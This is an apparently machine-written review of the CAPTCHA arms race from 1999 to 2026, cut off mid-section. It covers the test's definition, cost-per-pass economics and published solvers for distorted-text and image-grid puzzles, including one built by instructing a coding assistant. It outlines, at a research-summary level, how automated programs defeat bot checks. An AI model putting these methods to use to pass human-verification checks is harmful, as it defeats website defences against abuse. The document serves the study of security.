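# What the CAPTCHA arms race shows about tests that people pass and machines fail

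## How a gap between people and machines works as a defence

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website generates and marks automatically to let people through and stop programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person questions a hidden partner and tries to decide whether it is a machine; in a CAPTCHA, a computer is the judge. Early versions asked visitors to type a distorted word, and later ones ask them to click on every picture that contains, for example, a bus or a fire hydrant. According to *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026), over a quarter of the top million websites use CAPTCHAs.

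The abuse these tests are meant to stop nearly always depends on scale. In November 1999 the news site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and logged each voter's network (IP) address to prevent repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues tell this story in *CAPTCHA* (2003), the paper that formally defined the idea, alongside examples of programs that opened thousands of free email accounts a minute, spam, and password guessing by trying every candidate. One extra vote or account does little damage, so a defence can let the occasional program through as long as getting through in bulk is too expensive.

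### The founding definition

Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a test that most people can pass and current programs cannot. Formally, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if any program that passes it with probability greater than η would yield a solution to an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. In a (0.95, 0.9, 0.01)-CAPTCHA, for example, at least 95% of people pass more than nine times in ten, and no program could pass more than once in a hundred without an advance in AI.

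Only experiments with people can establish that people pass a CAPTCHA. The argument that programs fail is modelled on cryptography, where researchers show that breaking a cipher would require an efficient method nobody has, such as one for factoring very large numbers. By the same reasoning, the founders of CAPTCHA argue that whoever breaks one has at least advanced AI. It is impossible to prove that every program will fail, because the human brain, viewed as a mechanism, is itself a program that passes. The argument therefore rests on experts' agreement about what programs cannot do at present, and the founders concede that many AI researchers expect machines to solve all such problems eventually.

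The word "public" in the name also means that the attacker may know exactly how the test works, with only the random numbers behind each instance kept secret. If a website asked visitors whether a paragraph from a secret book made sense, the test might well separate people from machines, but it would not be a CAPTCHA, because anyone who got hold of the book could pass without any better AI. The website must also know the right answer to a question that its own computers could not answer, so it picks a word first and then distorts it.

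### Measuring the gap

The gap is the human pass rate minus the machine pass rate on the same test, at a stated burden on people. Burden means the time a test takes, the number of tests in a row, and the share of people the test shuts out, such as colour-blind visitors if it depends on colour. Von Ahn and colleagues set no time limit in their definition, remarking only that a CAPTCHA that takes people a long time is probably useless in practice. This omission matters because a designer can nearly always widen the gap by demanding more effort from people.

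Repeating a test widens the gap between people and programs. If people pass a test 90% of the time and programs pass it 10% of the time, requiring at least four passes in five attempts lets people through 92% of the time and programs about 0.05%. The founders of CAPTCHA showed that repetition can bring any positive gap, however small, as close to 100 percentage points as one likes. But the number of repetitions needed rises with the inverse square of the original gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests a visitor must take, so a small gap is nearly useless on a sign-up page.

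Distortion is the other way, but it tends to lower people's accuracy along with the machine's. In *Framework for Evaluation of Text Captchas* (2013), Thomas, Punera and colleagues gave 10,000 CAPTCHAs to 20 expert subjects, 203 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and a solver program. They raised one kind of distortion at a time and kept the others low. When they made the letters overlap, the program's accuracy fell to very low levels only after about 60% overlap, by which point human accuracy had collapsed too. Warping and shearing the letters had similar results. Erasing strokes worked better, because beyond a certain level the program failed while people could still read the letters tolerably well. We can therefore learn very little from a lower machine pass rate on a harder version without knowing the human pass rate on that same version.

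Measured human success also depends on who took the test and what counted as a pass. At moderate distortion, the Mechanical Turk workers in that experiment scored 10 to 15% below the experts. Scoring by character instead of by whole string can mislead even more. In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (their term for CAPTCHAs), Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues at Microsoft (2005) tested distortions on employees of a large software company, most of them graduates. The employees read warped eight-character strings almost perfectly up to a threshold of distortion and very badly beyond it. On two new designs that the group recommended, people read about 90% of characters correctly, but a website accepts only whole strings. If errors were independent, someone who reads 91% of characters correctly would pass an eight-character test 47% of the time. Errors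 probably cluster in the harder strings, which would raise that figure, but the study does not establish a 90% pass rate.

### Why one pass in a hundred can be too many

In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues also set the target that later CAPTCHA work used as its reference point. People should pass at a rate approaching 90%, and automatic scripts should succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts (0.01%), depending on the cost of the attack and the value of the service. They warned that a test that people pass 90% of the time and machines pass 1% of the time may not be good enough. A year earlier, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard had proposed a human pass rate above 80% and the same 0.01% limit for scripts.

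If people pass a test 90% of the time, cutting the machine pass rate from 1% to 0.01% matters even though it widens the gap only from 89 points to 89.99. This is because a program that fails tries again, while a person who fails twice gets annoyed and may leave.

If a program passes a single test with probability p, and each try is a fresh and independent test, its chance of at least one pass in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A program that passes 20% of the time fails five times running with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, so it gets through within five tries 67% of the time. The average number of attempts for one pass is 1/p. That gives the cost per pass:

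cost per pass = cost per attempt ÷ p

An attack pays when a pass is worth more than this. The table works it through for an attempt that costs 0.0002 cents.

| Machine pass rate | At least one pass in 5 tries | At least one pass in 100 tries | Average attempts per pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | nearly 100% | 5 | 0.001 cents |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | 100 | 0.02 cents |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 10,000 | 2 cents |

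Chellapilla and Simard explain the target pass rate for machines, 1 in 10,000, as the cost of an automatic attempt divided by the cost of having a person do the job. If a person's answer costs 2 cents, the target implies that an automatic attempt costs 0.0002 cents. At that pass rate, running software and hiring someone cost the attacker the same per correct answer. Making the test even harder for machines gains a website nothing, because the attacker will pay people instead.

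Meeting the target also doesn't guarantee that the attack becomes unprofitable. In *Stopping Outgoing Spam*, Goodman and Rounthwaite (2004) estimated what a sign-up test for free email accounts would cost spammers. They took 2 cents as an upper bound on the cost of getting one test solved, and assumed that one message in a thousand draws a complaint that closes the account. A spammer then sends about 1,000 messages per account, so the test adds 0.002 cents to the cost of each. The cheapest spammers they knew of charged 0.0025 cents a message, and 0.01 cents or more was common. At those prices, spam would have remained profitable even if no program could ever pass the test.

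The proposed remedy was to keep the same test but limit how many messages a user can send after passing it. Requiring new users to solve another test for every 100 messages, but only for their first 1,000, would raise a spammer's cost to as much as 0.02 cents a message, while long-standing customers would soon face no more tests. Making it easier to complain about spam would also help, because accounts would close sooner. A daily message limit does almost nothing, because each account sends fewer messages a day but survives for more days.

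In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) call the 2005 target too ambitious and count a scheme as broken once a program reaches a 1% success rate. They point out that blind guessing can succeed. One early scheme drew its words from a list of 561, so a program that never looked at the image would pass about 0.18% of the time, eighteen times the rate the 2005 target permits. They also note that websites usually limit the number of attempts per IP address. With five tries per address, a program with a 1% success rate would get through from about 49 of every 1,000 addresses. Whether that is tolerable depends on what addresses cost the attacker, because the cost per pass decides whether anyone bothers to attack. Neither threshold therefore suits every website, though 1% is useful as a common standard for research.

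The retry formula can also understate the danger. A solver can ask for a new image whenever it is unsure, which makes it right more often on the tests it does answer. Bursztein and colleagues therefore report how many tests a solver attempts separately from how many of its answers are correct. Some services also show several challenges in one visit. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's image solver had accuracies of 58% and 43.5% on two kinds of challenge but passed 92.6% of whole sessions, so a pass rate is hard to interpret unless it is labelled as per challenge or per session.

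### Attackers that learn

So far we have assumed that p is constant. In practice it rises, because the attacker is a learning attacker, meaning one whose tools improve through training on the test itself or through general progress in AI.

Attackers began training on the test itself early on. For each scheme they attacked, Chellapilla and Simard labelled 2,500 examples by hand and used most of them to train a neural network to recognise the characters. The network's design stayed the same across schemes, and only the step that located the characters needed custom work. An attacker does this work once per scheme, so for a large attacker the work per pass soon becomes negligible. Bursztein and colleagues measure a scheme's resistance to this kind of training by its "learnability", the number of labelled examples a classifier needs to reach a given precision. The founders' insistence on public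 code makes the training easier, because anyone who can run the generator can produce as many labelled examples as they like.

A general model can solve a test without being trained on examples of it. Sivakorn and Gottlieb built their solver from two models that had learned to match images with words from other data, and used their labelled challenges only to choose between models and adjust settings. If an attacker's tool was trained on one scheme, a new font or a new kind of clutter may force the attacker to label new examples, but a redesign helps against a general model only if it requires something that such models cannot yet do.

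Chellapilla and colleagues observed that people do not get better at reading distorted letters nearly as quickly as machines do. *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)* (2005), by Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, found that most companies were reluctant to make their tests harder for fear of putting customers off, even though most of the schemes then in use were vulnerable.

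### Three courses the arms race could take

One possibility is that the gap shrinks steadily. The Microsoft group expected this in 2005, when it wrote that the "sweet spot" of tests that are easy for people and hard for programs gets smaller as computers improve. It would be evidence of steady shrinking if each new design, measured at launch and at the same burden on people, had a narrower gap than the one before. If defenders try to keep machines out regardless, people will instead take longer to solve the tests and fail them more often.

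In a stable balance, attackers would stop improving their tools once further improvement cost more than it brought in, and websites would stop hardening their tests once lost customers cost more than abuse. A single design would then stay in use for years, with its machine pass rate, its burden on people and its cost per pass all roughly level while AI in general improved. A low level of abuse is weak evidence of this balance by itself, since attackers may have hired people or moved to an easier website. The balance can also last after the gap between people and machines has closed, because a test that programs pass as often as people do may still deter an attacker if each attempt is expensive enough.

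The founders of CAPTCHA, von Ahn and colleagues, hoped that the tests could be renewed repeatedly. They argue that when a program solves the current problem, the website can switch to another, and the new program does not undo the protection the old test already gave. A CAPTCHA has to hold only for the short time a visitor has to answer, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years, against programs that do not exist yet. Under renewal, the machine pass rate would drop at each new test and climb again afterwards. Later tests would also have to start with as wide a gap between people and machines as earlier ones, and last about as long. If each test lasts half as long as the one before, the defender is on the way to running out of tests.

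Dawkins and Krebs give a similar list for biology in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). One lineage may drive the other to extinction, the contest may settle when one or both sides reach an optimum, or it may cycle without end. They add that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. The parallel with CAPTCHAs is loose, because the people taking the tests hardly adapt at all and the designers have to change the tests instead. Designers can keep making new tests only while there are further tasks that most people find quick and easy, that a computer can generate and mark, and that general AI models still fail.

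## Distorted text, 2000 to 2014

The first widely used CAPTCHAs depended on a perceptual gap, meaning that people see, hear or read something better than machines do. Distorted text was the obvious choice because, as Chellapilla and colleagues pointed out, people practise reading letters from childhood, every letter has a key on the keyboard, and a computer of the time could generate more than 300 eight-character images a second. At Carnegie Mellon, Manuel Blum's group built Gimpy, which showed about seven different words overlapping in pairs, and the visitor had to type any three. Yahoo put a simpler version, EZ-Gimpy, on the sign-up page for its free email. It showed one warped word, from a list of only 561, on a cluttered background.

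### Words and letters, 2003 to 2005

Mori and Malik (2003), in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, broke both schemes. Their programs sampled points on the edges in an image, recorded where the other edges lay around each point, and looked for known letters or words with a similar pattern. One program found letters first, then checked which of them could spell a word on the list. It read 158 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images (83%). The other matched whole words and read 176 (92%). The overlaps in Gimpy are so heavy that even a person can barely read a single letter cut out of the image. The whole-word program still named three correct words in 33% of Gimpy images, but the test had only 24 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 53%.

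A year later, *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs* (Moy et al., 2004) reported success rates of 99% on EZ-Gimpy and 78% on Gimpy-r, a variant with four letters. Mori and Malik did not test people on their images, but even a perfect human score on EZ-Gimpy would now be only one percentage point higher than the program's.

According to the SIAM News article *Up to the Challenge*, Blum was delighted because Mori and Malik had used a general technique. The founders of CAPTCHA had hoped for such a technique when they argued that breaking a CAPTCHA would advance AI. Manber, a former computer science professor then at Yahoo, was gracious but added that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done."

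In August 2004, Yahoo replaced EZ-Gimpy with a scheme that used random letters and digits instead of dictionary words, crossed by lines and arcs. Chellapilla and Simard attacked it the same year, along with five other schemes, and reported a machine pass rate of 45.7%, against 34.4% for EZ-Gimpy. Their method didn't use EZ-Gimpy's word list, which is the only reason the replacement looks weaker. Attackers who used the list had already reached 92% and 99%, so the replacement roughly halved the best published pass rate. The new rate was still more than 4,000 times the 0.01% that the Microsoft researchers thought acceptable.

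Their method located the characters before recognising them, so they calculated the pass rate as

machine pass rate = s × r^n

where s is the share of images in which the program located the characters correctly, r is the share of located characters it recognised, and n is the length of the string. Across the six schemes r varied little, from 82% to 96%, while s ran from 95% on Register.com's images down to 10% on Google's, where the letters often touched. For Google the result was 0.102 × 0.893^6.5, or 4.9%. A perfect recogniser would have raised that only to about 10%, but a program that located every character would have passed 48% of the time.

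*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) compared people with a neural network at recognising distorted characters. The researchers showed single characters to 44 employees of a large software company, with each character in its own box so that nobody had to search for it. They gave the same test to a network trained on 90,000 characters with the same kind of distortion. The network did as well as people or better on all seven kinds of warping and clutter, which were tested at levels from mild to extreme. When the researchers rippled the strokes of the letters, people did poorly at the two highest of the four levels, but the network recognised more than 99.5% of characters at the third level and more than 96% at the fourth.

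Unlike the people, the network had trained on exactly these distortions, in a single font. This is still the right comparison for a website, because an attacker can train a program on the scheme and visitors will not practise. On single letters, people therefore did only as well as the network at best, and heavier distortion would only keep more people out.

### From recognising letters to separating them

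Defenders turned to segmentation, which means finding where each character begins and ends. People do this without noticing. A program has to try its recogniser at a great many positions and reject everything that is not a character, such as stray arcs or the right half of one letter joined to the left half of the next. There are far too many such fragments to sample properly in training. The program must then choose among the remaining candidates, and there are 125,970 ways to pick 8 characters from 20 candidates. Chellapilla and Simard therefore proposed filling the image with arcs that could pass for pieces of letters, and Microsoft used a version of this design for Hotmail registrations. The two researchers knew that their earlier attacks would fail on it, but they had no automatic segmentation program to test it with.

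*A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008) describes a program that Yan and El Ahmad wrote in the summer of 2007 to locate the individual characters in Microsoft's CAPTCHA images. They studied 100 images from Microsoft's website, then ran the program on 500 new ones. It located all eight characters in the right order in 92% of them, taking about 80 milliseconds an image. They did not run a recogniser, so their overall success rate of about 61% is an estimate, 0.92 × 0.95^8, which uses the 95% recognition rate per character from Microsoft's own research. The CAPTCHA was weak partly because its thick arcs did not cross the letters, a choice made to keep the text legible. The arcs also differed from letters in size, shape and position. Every string had exactly eight characters, so the program could work out when two were still joined.

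Yahoo's scheme connected neighbouring letters with lines. By its description, it was the replacement of August 2004 or a close relative. Yan and El Ahmad separated the letters in 77% of images, for an estimated pass rate of 60%. Yahoo withdrew the scheme and in March 2008 introduced one that pressed the letters together. By October, the two researchers had published results for that scheme too, separating the letters in 33% of images for an estimated pass rate of 26%. The new strings varied in length, which should have made them harder to break, but the width of the text revealed the number of letters. The figure for Google's scheme, which also crowded its letters, was 8.7%, and Google appeared to have repaired it before the paper was printed. In *The robustness of a new CAPTCHA*, El Ahmad, Yan and Marshall later separated the letters in 78% of images from a new design at Megaupload, a file-sharing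 site.

Yan and El Ahmad thought crowding was the most promising defence, if a website implemented it properly. But it also makes text harder for people to read, because "rn" pressed together looks like "m" and "cl" looks like "d". They judged that 6% of Google's challenges in 2007, and about 10% of those in Yahoo's new scheme, were so ambiguous that they were barely usable, a problem they had rarely seen in Yahoo's older scheme.

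In 2011 Bursztein and colleagues tested a tool called Decaptcha on 15 schemes from popular websites. Its success rate passed the 1% threshold on 13 of them, seven of which required no new algorithm. NBC News reported success rates of 43% for eBay, 42% for Reddit, 35% for Slashdot and 25% for Wikipedia. When Decaptcha could not find the boundaries between letters, it could often guess them if the scheme used a fixed string length. Only Google's own scheme and reCAPTCHA, a service that Google also ran and supplied to other websites, resisted the tool. According to The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011), Digg then switched to reCAPTCHA. This was sensible for a single site, but attackers had more to gain from breaking a design as more websites shared it.

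### Programs that do both jobs at once

The difficulty of separating letters protects a website only if an attacker's program has to do this as a separate step. Chellapilla and colleagues had noted in 2005 that a program doesn't have to, and that people very likely separate and recognise letters at the same time. Chellapilla and Simard had sketched a program that would apply its recogniser everywhere in the image, collect all the candidate letters, and choose the most probable combination.

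Ten years after that sketch, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues (2014), in *The End is Nigh*, built a solver on much the same principle. It proposes many cuts, scores each resulting piece for its resemblance to a known character, and chooses among the possible readings by a vote. Most of the pieces are not real characters, but these score badly and so have little effect on the result. Without being adjusted for each scheme, the solver passed between 5.3% (Yahoo) and 55.2% (Baidu's 2013 version) of the time. The paper's introduction gives 22.7% for reCAPTCHA's 2011 version and 22.3% for its 2013 version, though the abstract gives 33.3%. An early version of the program could spend nine hours on a single 12-letter string. Even after speeding it up, the researchers thought that reproducing it would cost more than hiring people to do the work.

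Two of the websites had redesigned their tests in the meantime. Baidu changed to hollow letters, and the solver's pass rate rose from 38.7% to 55.2%. reCAPTCHA used more aggressive distortions, which lowered the solver's pass rate on its test by a third of a percentage point. Bursztein and colleagues have since added a warning to the web page of their 2011 study that its design advice is obsolete because attackers now have general methods.

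Google's own staff had meanwhile obtained a far higher figure. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) described a network built to read house numbers in street photographs for Google's maps. It takes in a whole image and outputs the whole string, and they suspect that its early layers learn to locate and separate the characters. They trained a similar network on millions of reCAPTCHA images, and it correctly read 99.8% of a test set of 100,000 from the hardest category. This figure is a poor guide to how often bots were passing reCAPTCHA that year, because it is for single words when each challenge had two, and an outside attacker could not easily have obtained millions of labelled examples. But it shows that a machine could learn to read the hardest text Google showed people.

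### The measurements by year

| Year | Scheme | Study | Machine result | What the result counts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | EZ-Gimpy (Yahoo) | Mori and Malik | 92% | Whole word, 191 images | – |
| 2003 | Gimpy | Mori and Malik | 33% | Three words, 24 images | – |
| 2004 | EZ-Gimpy | Moy et al. | 99% | Whole word | – |
| 2004 | Yahoo's replacement | Chellapilla and Simard | 45.7% | Whole string, calculated | – |
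| 2004 | Google | Chellapilla and Simard | 4.9% | Whole string, calculated | – |
| 2005 | Single letters, strongest rippling | Chellapilla and colleagues | Over 96% | One character, position given | Poor |
| 2008 | Microsoft | Yan and El Ahmad | 61% | Whole string, estimated | About 90% of characters on similar designs |
| 2008 | Yahoo, connecting lines | Yan and El Ahmad | 60% | Whole string, estimated | Ambiguity rare |
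| 2008 | Yahoo, crowded letters | Yan and El Ahmad | 26% | Whole string, estimated | About 10% of challenges ambiguous |
| 2008 | Google, crowded letters | Yan and El Ahmad | 8.7% | Whole string, estimated | 6% of challenges ambiguous |
| 2011 | eBay | Bursztein and colleagues | 43% | Whole challenge | 93% |
| 2011 | Baidu | Bursztein and colleagues | 1–10% | Whole challenge | 90–93% |
| 2011 | reCAPTCHA | Bursztein and colleagues | Under 1% | Whole challenge | 72–75% |
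| 2013 | reCAPTCHA, hardest text | Goodfellow and colleagues | 99.8% | One word of two, millions of training images | – |
| 2014 | eBay | Bursztein and colleagues | 51.4% | Whole challenge | 93% (2011 figure) |
| 2014 | Baidu, 2011 version | Bursztein and colleagues | 38.7% | Whole challenge | 90–93% (2011 figure) |
| 2014 | reCAPTCHA, 2011 version | Bursztein and colleagues | 22.7% | Whole challenge | 72–75% (2011 figure) |

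The figures in the column of machine results are not directly comparable. Some are for single characters and others for words or whole strings, so the single-letter result looks too high beside the rest. Researchers measured some rates and calculated others from two separate steps. Each figure also depends on how much effort one group chose to make, so a low rate may mean that the test was strong or that the group put little effort into the attack.

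The human pass rates are even less reliable. Those for 2011 come from an earlier survey of paid workers. The researchers did not know the correct answers, so they reported an optimistic estimate. This leaves only a few schemes for which the gap between human and machine pass rates can be calculated.

### A slope or a staircase?

The best evidence comes from schemes attacked in both the 2011 and 2014 studies. If people's accuracy did not change, the gap between people and machines fell from 50 points to about 42 on eBay's test, from at least 80 to a little over 50 on Baidu's 2011 version, and from more than 70 to about 50 on reCAPTCHA's 2011 version. Machine pass rates rose only from 25% to 28% on Wikipedia's test, but on CNN's they rose from between 10% and 24% to 51%. These uneven gains look like the effect of one new method, which helped a great deal where letters overlapped in ways the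 old tool could not handle and very little elsewhere. A steady improvement in machine reading would probably have raised pass rates more evenly.

The best published machine pass rate on Yahoo's CAPTCHA fell with each redesign. It was 99% on EZ-Gimpy, 46% to 60% on the text with connecting lines, 26% on the first crowded version, and 5.3% on the version that the 2014 solver faced. None of the redesigns brought the rate below 1%.

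How long a repair lasted varied, with no sign that each lasted half as long as the one before. A published attack broke Yahoo's first replacement within months, yet Yahoo seems to have kept it, or something very like it, for more than three years afterwards. Microsoft's arcs lasted from the spring of 2004 until the summer of 2007, and Yahoo's crowded letters lasted seven months at most. reCAPTCHA survived the 2011 tests, but another group soon broke that version with a specially tuned program, and Google's network could read the hardest text by the end of 2013. These dates are rough because researchers held back results at companies' request and criminals do not publish theirs.

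Some of what made reCAPTCHA hard for machines also made it hard for people. In the 2011 figures it turned away 25% to 28% of human attempts, about four times eBay's 7%. Its human success rate was some 20 points lower than eBay's, and its machine success rate was about 42 points lower. Baidu's test let machines through at most 10% of the time, while people passed more than 90% of the time. Compared with Baidu, reCAPTCHA reduced machine success by only a few points, but its human success rate was nearly 20 points lower. Baidu therefore had the wider gap between human and machine success, although its test counted as broken and reCAPTCHA did not.

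reCAPTCHA may have been difficult partly because of the words it used. As von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues explain in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), the service showed words from scanned books that character-recognition software had failed to read, so that visitors would help to digitise them. When Bursztein and colleagues generated imitations of five schemes, people scored about the same on four of them as on the originals, but did better on the imitation reCAPTCHA, scoring 93%.

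The claim of a steadily shrinking gap therefore does not fit text CAPTCHAs well. Until about 2011, their history was closer to what the founders had hoped for, with new designs replacing broken ones, except that the later designs were harder for people to read. This renewal stopped because the new solvers no longer depended on the particular trick a designer had used to hide the letters.

### Google moves away from text

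Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that their result did not weaken reCAPTCHA as a whole. By 2013 the service assessed visitors using a variety of cues, and the distorted text mainly kept them engaged while the service collected those cues. They conceded that distorted text had become much less useful as a test by itself.

In December 2014 Google cited the 99.8% figure when it announced a new version of reCAPTCHA, which for many visitors replaced the text with a box to tick beside the words "I'm not a robot". Visitors whom the software could not confidently classify still got a puzzle. On a computer this could still be distorted text, but on phones Google had begun asking people to pick out matching pictures.

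## Image grids, 2014 to 2026

Google introduced the picture puzzles in 2014 as part of reCAPTCHA v2. They depend on another perceptual gap, because people recognise a bus or a bowl of soup at a glance, while programs had only recently begun to name objects in ordinary photographs reliably. Websites were still using the puzzles in September 2026. Google redesigned them, but researchers kept attacking them, so the service offers a ten-year record of a deployed test and its solvers.

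### Matching pictures, 2016

The first version showed a sample picture, usually with a word such as "wine", and nine candidates. The visitor had to select the candidates that showed the same kind of thing. *I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) described a program that sent the pictures to online image-labelling services, then selected the three candidates whose labels fitted best. It passed 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking about 19 seconds for each. A version that ran on ordinary hardware without online services passed 41.57%.

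Lenient marking accounted for part of this success. An answer could pass with one wrong picture among the right ones, or with one right picture missing if there were at least three. About three-quarters of challenges had exactly two right pictures, so the program could select a third without risking failure. On 700 saved challenges, the program using the best labelling service chose exactly the right set 40.2% of the time, but would have passed 61.2% under the lenient marking. Stricter marking would have removed this advantage but made the test harder for visitors, since a few of the pictures were too small for people to make out either.

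The test also kept reusing the same pictures. Sivakorn and colleagues labelled 3,000 of them by hand, and during the live test the program found about two-thirds of the sample pictures in this collection. Ten kinds of content, mostly food, made up more than 90% of the challenges. In Facebook's version of the test, the wrong pictures had nothing to do with the right ones, which made them easy to rule out, and the program passed 83.5% of 200 challenges.

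After the researchers disclosed their results, Google changed the puzzles and the checks around them. But Polakis, one of the three researchers, thought in a 2018 talk that it had become unrealistic to tell people from bots with straightforward tasks (*In Deep Trouble*). Google's next redesign gave some reason to doubt this.

### Street scenes and object detectors, 2019 to 2020

By 2019 the puzzles showed cluttered street scenes. Google often cut a single photograph into squares, so that a bus might fill three and leave a sliver of its roof in a fourth. In another variant, a new picture replaced each one the visitor clicked, until none showed the object. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, 2021) tested the older methods on this version. Four commercial image-recognition services passed between 19% and 47% of challenges, and a classifier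 that the group had trained on more than 98,000 images passed 21%. The redesign had worked in the sense that the approach that passed 71% of the time in 2016 now failed more often than not. But even the weakest tool's pass rate was nineteen times the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues had counted a text scheme as broken.

Hossen and colleagues then trained an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it recognises in a whole photograph. Their solver selected every square that a matching box touched. In March 2020 or shortly before, it passed 83.25% of 788 tests, taking about 20 seconds on each. Crowded letters had failed as a defence in much the same way. In both cases, programs had struggled to interpret separate pieces, and most of that difficulty disappeared once they processed the whole image.

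Google had also begun to blur some pictures or add noise to them. On 52 very noisy images, the detector found 114 of 203 target objects. It found 149 after training on artificially degraded pictures, and 167 (82%) after further training on 500 noisy images from reCAPTCHA. The group told Google about an early version of the solver in August 2019 and saw no change that would have stopped it.

Neither study measured how often ordinary visitors passed, so the gap between people and machines is uncertain. The nearest substitute is the pass rate of solving services that employ people. In 2016 one such service passed 321 of 700 picture challenges, a worse rate than the program's, although the service was overloaded and its workers were new to the format. In 2020 five services had pass rates between 67.2% and 98.2%. The best beat the object detector by 15 percentage points, and two did worse than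 it. Each service averaged more than 70 seconds, so the software was at least three and a half times as fast.

### Single challenges and whole sessions

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their program solved 100% of the tests, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. This comparison makes progress look faster than it was. It omits the 83.25% from 2020, and the 71% is the 2016 figure for single challenges, while the 100% is for whole sessions, in which the service can set one challenge after another until it accepts the visitor.

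The number of challenges the program needed varied widely. In one series of 100 sessions it always got through, but it needed an average of 19 challenges per session and 91 in the longest. In the most favourable set-up the average was 2.7. In another, the program passed about 20 sessions and then got stuck, and the researchers gave up after nearly 200 challenges. Its model named the main object correctly in 82.4% of single pictures, and the program skipped some challenges about objects it could not recognise.

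Plesner and colleagues also had one person take the test under the same conditions as the program in its most favourable set-up. The person needed 3.5 challenges on average and the program needed 2.7, a difference that could easily be chance. One volunteer is weak evidence about the public, but the result suggests that people and the program no longer differed in how many challenges they needed.

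Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program passed 92.6% of sessions in 2026, which was not a decline from 100%. They allowed at most 20 challenges per session, started every session in a fresh browser with no history, and tested the login pages of working websites as well as demonstration pages. Successful sessions took a median of three challenges and 57 seconds.

Their results also show that the simple retry formula fits a real service badly. If each attempt succeeded independently 43.5% of the time and one success were enough, a program would fail 20 times in a row in about one session in 90,000. It actually failed in 37 of 500. A correct answer does not always end a session, because the service keeps giving challenges to visitors whose browser or behaviour looks suspicious. The rates for single challenges are probably too low, though, because Sivakorn and Gottlieb counted only exactly correct answers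 and Google marks more leniently.

The pass rate also depended on the type of grid. The program passed 99.5% of sessions that contained only grids of nine separate pictures, and 88.4% of sessions that contained only photographs cut into sixteen squares. It could usually detect a motorcycle, but had more trouble identifying which squares the motorcycle occupied.

*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026), another study from the same month, reports a solver that got 181 of 206 live puzzles right at the first attempt and passed all 100 sessions.

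| Year | Study | Single challenge | Whole session | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Sivakorn and colleagues | 70.78% of 2,235 | – | Live websites |
| 2020 | Hossen and colleagues | – | 83.25% of 788, most with one puzzle | Live websites |
| 2024 | Plesner and colleagues | 82.4% of single pictures | 100% in most set-ups, no cap on challenges | Google's demonstration page |
| 2026 | Sivakorn and Gottlieb | 58% (nine pictures), 43.5% (sixteen squares), exact answers only | 92.6% of 500, at most 20 challenges | Demonstration and live login pages |
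| 2026 | Salman and Bicakci | 87.9% of 206 | 100% of 100 | Google's demonstration page |

### Training data, money and skill

Because the studies count different things, the clearest change over the decade is in what an attacker needs. The amount of labelled data rose and then fell. The 2016 solver used 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. Hossen and colleagues used 6,900 images they labelled themselves, along with a large public collection. Plesner and colleagues used about 14,000, most of them already published. Sivakorn and Gottlieb trained nothing. They used two free models, one that measures how well each picture fits the word in the question and one that locates the named object in a photograph. These models accept any word, while Plesner and colleagues' classifier recognised 13 kinds of object.

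Hossen and colleagues trained their detectors for 17 days on a server with a consumer graphics card. Running Halligan, a general solver from 2025, on a commercial AI model cost about 2.4 cents a challenge. The 2026 solver needed only a laptop without a separate graphics card, and analysed a challenge in under a second. Sivakorn and Gottlieb put the electricity at 10 to 15 joules a challenge, so one kilowatt-hour would cover at least 240,000 challenges. Recognising the pictures costs so little per attempt that its cost per pass is tiny at any of the pass rates in the table.

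The evidence on skill is more mixed. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used an AI assistant to help write their program. They also tested a version that was only written instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. On saved challenges, it got 191 of 200 nine-picture grids and 101 of 200 sixteen-square grids exactly right. They conclude that someone with no technical knowledge can now defeat reCAPTCHA. But the assistant took an average of 38 seconds on a nine-picture grid and 84 on a sixteen-square grid, so live sessions with several challenges tended to expire before it finished, and there is no live pass rate for it. It was also expensive, at 15 cents for a nine-picture grid and 27 for a sixteen-square grid. The solving service in the 2016 study charged 0.2 cents for a person's answer, so at that price an unskilled attacker would have done much better to hire people. Faster and cheaper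 assistants would weaken both objections.

### A solver that labels its own examples

Salman and Bicakci combined two kinds of model to avoid wasting computation. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, can recognise objects that nobody trained it to find in CAPTCHAs, but it does as much computing for the hundredth taxi as for the first. A specialised classifier is far quicker but recognises only the kinds of object in its training data. They used the classifier that Plesner and colleagues had published, which takes 4 milliseconds per picture, and a freely available vision-language model, which takes 225 milliseconds.

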